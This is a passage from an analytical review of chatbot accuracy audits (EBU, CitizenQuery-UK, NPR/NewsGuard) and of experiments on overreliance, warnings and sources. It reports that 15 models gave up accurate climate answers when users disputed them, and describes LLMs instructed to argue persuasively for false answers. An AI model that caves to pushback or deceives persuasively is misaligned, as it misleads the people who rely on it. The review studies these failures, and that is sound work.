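The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a much larger audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They chose topics that most of them had covered and did not try to make the questions hard. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity each question in a new chat with default settings.

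At the broadcasters, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They looked for problems with accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and for opinions the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

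Significant issues appeared in 45% of answers, and issues of any kind in 81%. Sources were the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would have been about 34%. The four assistants were nearly equal on accuracy, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

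The study's 45% figure includes correct answers with faulty sources as well as wrong answers. An answer could name the right Pope and still count because its link led to an irrelevant page. Faulty sourcing is a serious problem for people who want to check an answer, and for broadcasters whose names appear beside claims they never made. Other answers contained factual errors, such as a Copilot reply that named Francis as the current Pope and also gave the date of his death.

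The wording of the prompts may have affected the figures for sources. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would do this, and it may have encouraged assistants to credit the broadcaster wrongly. The EBU found that assistants still drew on other publishers, but without a comparison set of prompts that lacked the request, readers can't tell how much it changed the figures.

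The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with chatbots for audiences and the EBU used the report to call for more control over its members' content. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company over another, but not from being strict with all of them. Project teams checked every issue that a journalist had rated significant, which removes false alarms but doesn't find errors the journalist missed.

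The report gives no figure for how often two journalists would agree about the same answer. Suppose two journalists each find significant issues in 45 of the same 100 answers, but only 30 answers are on both lists. They then agree on 70 answers overall, and κ, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, is only about 0.4. Both would still report a rate of 45%, so the overall rate can vary less between journalists than their verdicts on individual answers do.

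The EBU compared only the BBC's results with an earlier round, from December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error of about 7 points. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate how much the technology improved.

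### Software that scores thousands of answers

EBU journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London, worked with partners on a less laborious method for questions about British government services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions with reference answers. An LLM wrote the questions and answers from 2,781 pages of the government's website, gov.uk, wording the questions the way people ask for advice on Reddit. Each question has an imaginary asker with a stated age, education, income and region. The researchers tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and OpenAI's four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500.

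Software first sets aside replies that do not answer the question. A small LLM then splits each remaining answer into separate claims and judges whether the facts in the reference answer support them. If the reference contains *K* facts and the chatbot makes *n* claims, of which *S* have support, then

precision = *S* / *n*

recall = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

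Suppose the reference answer about renewing a passport contains 4 facts, and a chatbot makes 10 claims, 6 of them supported. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.75. The four unsupported claims may be false, or they may be true but missing from the reference. The formula also counts supported claims, not distinct facts, so a chatbot that stated one fact four times could score 1.

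Mean scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and medians were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96. GPT-5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96, a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A model that scored 0.95 on 85% of questions and zero on the rest would produce almost the same figures. Majithia and colleagues call this pattern a "long tail" and consider it a barrier to trust, because most answers are good and users get no warning of the bad ones. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions.

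The judge's scores may be too high. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average, 0.87, although its answers contained about 17 more claims than the reference answers. An average that high requires the judge to have accepted at least 77% of the model's claims. If a reference contained 10 facts and the answer made 27 claims, those 10 facts would have to support about 21 of the claims. Some claims may have repeated or subdivided the same fact, but the judge may also have accepted claims that the reference did not contain. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and reported strong agreement but no κ.

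The models also answered without web search, so the scores measure what they retained about gov.uk from training. This may differ a good deal from what a chatbot finds when it can open the current page.

### The same questions every day

After Full Fact's trial, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. They scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. Full Fact published the results that October in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

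The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics, such as asylum support. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer may be right for a user in England but wrong for one in Scotland, so the auditor has to decide where the user lives before marking it.

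Asking the same questions every day can expose intermittent faults that a single day's audit would miss, but ten weeks of answers to 22 questions are still weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer any other question.

### Propaganda claims and search engines

Few audits compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares them with search engines. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. For example, one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots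 with web access and to four search engines.

About three quarters of the time, the chatbots clearly debunked the claims, and all six corrected the question about the monastery. They failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often. The six chatbots each answered 30 questions, for a total of 180 answers, but each story accounts for 12 of them, or nearly 7%. Replacing one easy story with a hard one could shift the result by several percentage points.

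NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with one good link and nine bad ones would pass, though the reader would still have to choose the good one. For chatbots, the comparison counted as failures only answers that did not challenge the claim at all. Both standards are lenient, and they do not show which tool would leave a person better informed.

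### Why the error rates differ

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. In an earlier test, NewsGuard (2025) found that leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time.

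| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Common searches about the news | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | False claims from foreign states | No clear debunking | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims in the news | Spreading the false claim | 35% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
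| EBU, 2025 | Common searches about the news | Any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU, 2025 | Common searches about the news | Any issue | 81% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | Fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The EBU and Forum AI each reported very different failure rates for the same answers, depending on what they counted as a failure. Adding criteria can only raise the share of answers that fail at least one. If an answer has a 12% chance of failing each of five independent criteria, it has a 47% chance of failing at least one.

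An audit's results also depend heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding problems with sources, the EBU found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Adversarial questions, which auditors choose or word to provoke errors, show how a chatbot handles falsehoods. An ordinary user can't use the failure rates on these questions to estimate how many of her own answers will be wrong, because she may ask about such claims only once a year.

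Auditors also differ in how they treat refusals. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report for NewsGuard that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones. Most of the gap came from Chinese chatbots declining to answer, which leaves a user uninformed but not misled. The EBU left refusals out of its ratings. CitizenQuery-UK classes a reply as a refusal if it points out a mistaken assumption in the question without answering it. If a chatbot had told the Which? researchers only that the ISA limit was £20,000, it would have corrected a costly mistake, but CitizenQuery-UK's software would have set the reply aside as a refusal.

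Web search can raise or lower a chatbot's error rate. According to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU, chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained live search. Their rate of false information nearly doubled over the same year. Search lets a chatbot answer questions about recent events, but it may also turn up propaganda. It may turn up corrections as well. Every model that had misjudged the aeroplane picture changed its answer after Full Fact published its article. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which selected evidence improved the models' verdicts.

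The language of the questions can change an audit's results. According to Euronews (2025), the newspaper Les Echos found that the chatbot of the French company Mistral repeated false claims about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Mistral attributed the problems to differences between assistants with and without web search. NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions only in English.

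### One answer under different rubrics

One question in the NPR test was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine Le Point and described what the magazine had supposedly reported. Le Point had published no such story, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI added in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and repeated this at the end.

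Under NPR's rubric, an answer counts as a debunking if its opening is right, its body accurately analyses the claim or its source at any point, and it reaches the right conclusion. An answer that meets none of these criteria is a complete failure, and one that meets only some is "muddled". The table shows how Meta AI's answer is graded under this rubric and two other rules.

| Rule | Relevant part of the answer | Verdict |
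|---|---|---|
| NPR's full rubric | The opening presents the false story as real reporting; a later caution is accurate | Muddled, which counts as a failure |
| NPR's rule for comparing chatbots with search engines | The caution challenges the claim | Not a failure |
| The EBU's criteria | The answer credits a magazine with a report that does not exist | Significant issue with accuracy and sources |

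If 25 of the 180 answers were muddled like this one and 20 challenged nothing, the failure rate would be 25% under NPR's full rubric and 11% under its rule for comparisons. Either could be the right figure to report, depending on whether people read to the end and learn that the story is doubtful, or stop after the first paragraph and come away believing it. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, doubted that a caution helps much when readers must scroll past several repetitions of the falsehood to reach it.

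### What audits leave out

Auditors remove much of what differs between users so that their results are comparable. The EBU's participants opened a new chat for every question, and Which? restored its computer to the same clean state between runs. But many people have accounts in which the chatbot stores their job, opinions and past questions. If those memories lead it to give a worried parent and a vaccine sceptic different answers, a test with a clean account will not show the difference. An auditor could set up accounts with different histories and ask the same questions from each, as in the paired tests with names.

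Asking a single question also can't show whether a chatbot will keep a correct answer when a user disputes it. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) describes a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users disputed them. But Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better response. The effect of a second message thus depends on what the user writes, and auditors rarely include one in their tests.

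An audit measures a chatbot's answers, not their consequences. If a chatbot accepts a £25,000 ISA allowance as correct, someone with £5,000 to invest loses nothing, but someone who pays in the full £25,000 breaks the tax rules. The auditor counts one error in either case. Finding out whether people would notice the mistake requires an experiment with users.

### How results date and how companies reply

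By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the EBU was calling for enforceable rules on AI companies, and it gave the 45% figure alongside that call. The figure is still good evidence about the assistants of mid-2025, but it doesn't show how often current ones fail. NPR's later result doesn't settle that either, because NPR used different questions and a different rubric.

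Reference answers go out of date as well. Majithia and colleagues expect changes to gov.uk to make their set outdated almost immediately, and they plan to update it regularly. When a rule changes, auditors who haven't yet updated their reference may mark correct answers wrong and accept outdated ones.

Companies often reply that an audit used the wrong version or the wrong questions. Google and OpenAI reasonably objected to Full Fact's use of developer interfaces, though Full Fact explained that it couldn't tell which versions people were using in the apps. Google also called the questions in the NPR test "rare" and unrepresentative. That limits how far the results apply to ordinary use, but Google, unlike outside auditors, has the records that could show how rare such questions are.

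Showing sources and encouraging users to check them, another common reply, helps only if the sources support the answer. According to NPR, research from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

Averages may put pressure on the industry, but users also need results for each product to choose a chatbot. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that the company reports averages without naming chatbots because the problem affects the whole industry, and individual scores would draw attention to the worst performer.

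Companies also fix the faults auditors report. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This protects people who ask those questions, but Bing would do better on a repeat of NPR's test even if its summaries were just as unreliable on all other false stories. Auditors can reduce this distortion by keeping some questions secret, as Majithia and colleagues do with one part of CitizenQuery-UK, and by writing new ones for each round.

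## Experiments on whether users rely on the right answers

Researchers test whether users would notice a mistake like the one about the ISA allowance by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording what they do with it. In the laboratory, unlike in ordinary use, someone knows which advice is right.

### Answering twice

In the usual design, a person answers a question alone, sees the chatbot's advice and then answers again. Psychologists first used it to study how people take advice from one another. The first answer shows what the person would have done without help. If a customer already thinks her deadline is 14 April and the shoe shop's bot gives the same date, her final answer will match the bot's, but nobody can tell whether she relied on it.

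Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

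Someone who always recognised the better answer would score 1 on both ratios. A low first ratio indicates underreliance, and a low second ratio indicates overreliance.

Suppose a user answers 100 questions, each with two options. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the chatbot is right, and she switches in 30 of them, so her first ratio is 0.75. In another 20 cases she is right and the chatbot is wrong. She keeps her answer in 8 of them, so her second ratio is 0.40. She gains 30 right answers and loses 12, so she gets 18 more right than she would have without the chatbot. She still over-relies on it, because she gave up 12 of the 20 right answers it disagreed with.

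Her gain also doesn't show that she can tell good advice from bad. If she had accepted all the advice, she would have gained 40 right answers and lost 20, for a net gain of 20 instead of 18. A person who switches at random, with the same probability *q* whether the advice is right or wrong, has ratios of *q* and 1 − *q*, which add up to 1. Hers add up to 1.15, so she is only slightly more selective than someone who switches at random.

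Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Suppose the user and the chatbot agreed on the other 40 questions and were right on 30 of them. She would have scored 50 alone, the chatbot 70, and the two together 68. By this standard her reliance was not appropriate, although the chatbot raised her score by 18 points.

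Other researchers combine the two kinds of error into one figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes measures that use the sum or ratio of the two. A single figure is easier to compare, but it can hide a change that reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that little research has examined whether the various measures are valid across domains.

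### Explanations and length

Many designers have hoped that explanations would help users spot bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by asking 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a simple classification program, not a chatbot. For half the participants, the program also highlighted the words that most affected its classification. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

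Highlighting raised the first ratio from 0.30 to 0.39, which was borderline statistically significant. The second ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.69, which could easily be chance. Without highlighting, participants switched in 30% of cases where the advice was right and 28% where it was wrong. They seem mostly to have kept their first answer regardless of the advice, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, so it may have made people a little more selective. Even then, they did not do significantly better with the program than alone.

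The kind of explanation can also raise one of the two ratios while lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people given explanations that included examples were more likely to switch to right advice than people given highlighting, but less likely to keep a right answer when given wrong advice than people given no explanation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. Explanations made people follow advice more often, and the increase was not detectably different for right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following it more often raises the share of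 appropriate decisions even if people are no better at spotting errors.

An LLM can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. To find out what readers can infer from such text, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people only the question and a model's response, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and which users normally can't see.

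One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

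People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may have contributed to this. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the two models answered only 50% and 55% of them correctly, so participants used to better performance would have expected more. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that depends only on whether they rated right answers higher than wrong ones.

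Longer explanations increased people's confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this ability with long explanations and 0.57 when given only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. Making replies longer may therefore increase users' trust without good reason.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

Users who can't judge individual answers well might still learn from experience how often a chatbot is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. For example, they had to decide whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an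 adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

The adviser was usually an LLM told to argue as persuasively as possible for a given answer, even a false one. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an always-wrong one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

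| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answer after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: LLM | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: LLM | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
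| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Experiment 1 had 123 psychology students, with only 37 to 44 in each group. Those who had seen the assistant make four errors in a row still switched 61% of the time. But they were very unsure about the last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 2, another 128 students did the same task without learning the right answers, and the assistant's record made almost no difference.

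The first two experiments took place at different times, so some other difference between the groups might have caused this contrast. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also chose a last question that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched made a mistake.

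With feedback, the previously helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. There were only 97 students in the two groups without feedback, so the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 20 points and does not show that people prefer bad advisers.

Feedback helped students learn which assistant was reliable, but a reliable assistant could then mislead them more easily. On the last question, students who had learned from feedback to trust the helpful assistant kept their right answer 33% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had the same assistant without feedback. A good record is a reason to trust a chatbot in general, but a user who relies on the record alone will also accept the occasional wrong answer.

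In Experiment 3, some advice was a single line that named an answer. This persuaded 17% of students overall, while conversation persuaded 42%. Conversation also helped students recognise the truth to some extent. In the first four conversations without feedback, the LLM persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints were no more persuasive when they were right than when they were wrong. So students could judge a particular argument to some extent, but they didn't become more suspicious of an assistant that kept making bad ones.

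How well people resisted false arguments depended on how sure they were. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that an LLM arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when the participant was 90% confident in the opposite answer. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about 1 point. Users often ask chatbots about things they don't know, where they are least protected against false arguments.

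Experiment 4 compared LLMs with human advisers, using adults recruited online. A good record helped the LLM much more than it helped the human advisers, possibly because the humans explained right answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the right answer, compared with about 5% for the LLM.

Even without a track record, the LLM persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation of Experiment 4. Among participants with the helpful assistant, the figure was 90% in the last conversation, but chance could explain the rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. However, the LLM was right more often in the first conversations than in the last. In a fairer comparison, with equal shares of right and wrong advice, the figure rose from 74% to 90%, so a good record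 may also add some trust.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. The researchers chose questions that people answer correctly only about half the time, and told participants not to look anything up. They also instructed the LLM to deceive when its assigned answer was false. A commercial chatbot would rarely be wrong in four conversations out of four.

The lack of feedback is more typical of ordinary use. People may find out weeks later, or never, that an answer was wrong, so they learn little about a chatbot's reliability even from frequent use.

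### Warmth and the decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on about half of them. Participants could look things up, as people can outside the laboratory, using search engines, other chatbots or any website. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

Yazan and colleagues gave half the participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one, which rewrote the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening that praised the question. After they adjusted for other factors, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. They therefore describe warmth as a cause of overreliance.

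Warmth may also just make people agree more, as explanations seem to do. It increased the odds of agreeing with right answers by nearly as much as it did for wrong ones, although the estimate for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth also did not detectably reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

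People differed greatly in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Participants who reported more trust in chatbots checked less. Among the frequent users in Pyae's survey, by contrast, trust and checking were almost unrelated. This difference may be because Yazan and colleagues recorded behaviour, while the survey relied on people's accounts of what they usually do. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so relying on the chatbot may have affected how much trust participants reported.

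Checking also didn't reliably lead to the truth. People who consulted another AI source were more often right, but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were confusing, so ordinary searching probably works better for most questions. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer is a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes named the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus of insects rather than a single animal.

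General suspicion of the chatbot did not work as well as checking its answers carefully. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. This is underreliance, which would have looked like good judgement in a study that showed people only wrong answers.

### When users ask their own questions

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the questions, but patients have to describe their own symptoms and may leave out an important one. An Oxford trial with 1,298 participants, led by Andrew Bean, tested how well members of the public could use LLMs to assess medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

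A benchmark would have recorded only the first figure. The difference may arise because users give too little information, pick the wrong condition from several the chatbot mentions, or reject a right answer. An experiment that shows people a fixed question and fixed advice can detect when they reject a right answer, but not when they would have given too little information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that medical benchmarks skip an important stage by supplying cases that someone has already put into a usable form.

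Access to other sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people answering medical questions could search the web as well as consult an AI. Searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

Sometimes the chatbot's advice is wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a structured test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. A user who followed such advice would be worse off than one who ignored it and called a doctor. In the same test, mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms shifted the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. The estimated odds ratio was 11.7, but the size of the effect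 is uncertain because the confidence interval ran from 3.7 to 36.6.

*CARE-Bench* also reports a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Many people are therefore exposed to these problems, though neither study measured how often such advice harms them.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), reports a trial with a more favourable result. Participants first rated how far they agreed with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

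Research with either tool strengthened belief in true statements and weakened belief in false ones. Chatbot users finished faster, in 17.9 minutes on average instead of 19.8. In a second trial, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or to support users' existing beliefs made no detectable difference. The two trials had 2,858 participants in all.

The evidence that chatbots and search worked equally well is less precise than the paper's title suggests. Research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by an estimated 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The trial makes a large harm from ordinary use unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate difference in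 either direction.

This finding is compatible with overreliance, because people who believe everything a chatbot says will still learn a good deal on average if it is usually right about the topic. The trial measured that average without separating the times the chatbot was right from the times it was wrong. In a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues cite, people who checked claims with ChatGPT's help were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when ChatGPT was wrong.

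The political trial also tested short sessions in one country with a few models, none of which searched the web. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* warns that the pattern may change with new models. The trial is still more directly useful than Jones and colleagues' experiments to a voter choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, because the chatbots in the first trial were not instructed to mislead and were compared with a tool the voter might otherwise use.

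### Stated uncertainty

One possible remedy is for the chatbot to state how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues had models write versions of their answers that began by saying they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence in the answers closely followed this wording. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the models' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

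Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, and in 82% of cases they chose the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can then look up the answer or ask an expert.

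The form of a warning also affects how users respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares warnings about individual pieces of text, relations within an answer and the answer as a whole. Warnings about individual pieces made people agree with the AI more. The other two kinds lowered people's confidence in their own answers without increasing agreement, and warnings about relations led people to check the internet less. Users may have taken the warnings as a sign that the system had already checked the answer for them.

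*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews another experiment, *Evaluating interventions for appropriate reliance on large language models*, in which 400 people worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate, which suggests that people also rejected more right answers. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

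### Sources

There is better evidence for showing users sources. The same review summarises *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a large experiment that separated the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced overreliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that sources in that experiment also supported reliance on right answers. Of the remedies tested here, sources come closest to improving both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios.

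*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar contrast. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. The participants chose what to use, so sceptical people may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

Sources do little to help users who don't open them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always provided links, but clicks on them made up only 1% of visits to websites other than AI tools. People who wanted to check an answer usually found their own pages. As the earlier research on random citations found, readers may trust an answer more just because it has citations, without learning anything about its accuracy.

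### Prompts to verify

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, tested whether a chatbot could prompt people to check its answers. According to McVerry, 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant each sent it one prompt and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. One group saw a small warning icon, a second had a verification button they could click, a third had to click the button before continuing, and a fourth had neither the icon nor the button.

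The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. These people were also less likely to accept the false claims. When checking was optional, nearly half of people did it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with. Requiring the click therefore gives better evidence that checking itself makes a difference, though it also interrupts every user, including those with a right answer.

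Every answer in the experiment was false, so any fall in trust counted as an improvement. The result therefore doesn't show whether verification helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them doubt more. It also doesn't show what people would do with the information, because the main measure was how credible they found it.

The shoe shop could test a verification button more fully by showing customers both right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept. Suppose its bot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and customers accept 95% of each. With the button, they accept 45 wrong answers instead of 95, but only 780 right ones instead of 855. If the shop tested only wrong answers, it would see that customers accepted 50 fewer of them, but not that they also rejected 75 more right ones. The button may still be worth having, since a customer who rejects a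 right answer might only have to make a phone call, while one who accepts a wrong deadline could lose the price of the boots.

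## Trials of effects on users' social lives and judgement

It is harder to measure a chatbot's effects on users' social lives and judgement than to count the customers who accept a wrong deadline from a shop's chatbot. People who ask a chatbot for recipes, gift ideas and family advice may end up seeing less of other people, or become surer that a quarrel was somebody else's fault. These effects may build up over hundreds of conversations, even if every answer is acceptable. To detect them, researchers follow people for weeks and compare them with others who used a chatbot differently or not at all.

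### Assigning people to use a chatbot, or to stop

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that the holidays or the season could have caused both changes, since the trial had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT.

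The trial could still compare ways of using a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. A participant assigned personal topics might ask ChatGPT to help her reflect on what she was grateful for, while an impersonal conversation might be about how historical events shaped modern technology.

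The other design starts with people who already use a chatbot and pays some of them to stop. Economists had already done this with Facebook when *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did it with ChatGPT. The design suits a widely used technology. Fewer and fewer people have never tried a chatbot, and an experiment on them would measure the effect of the first few weeks of use rather than of an established habit. But the effects of stopping are not simply those of starting in reverse, because someone who relies on a chatbot to write her reports has to find another way to write them, and she knows that she is in an experiment about doing without it.

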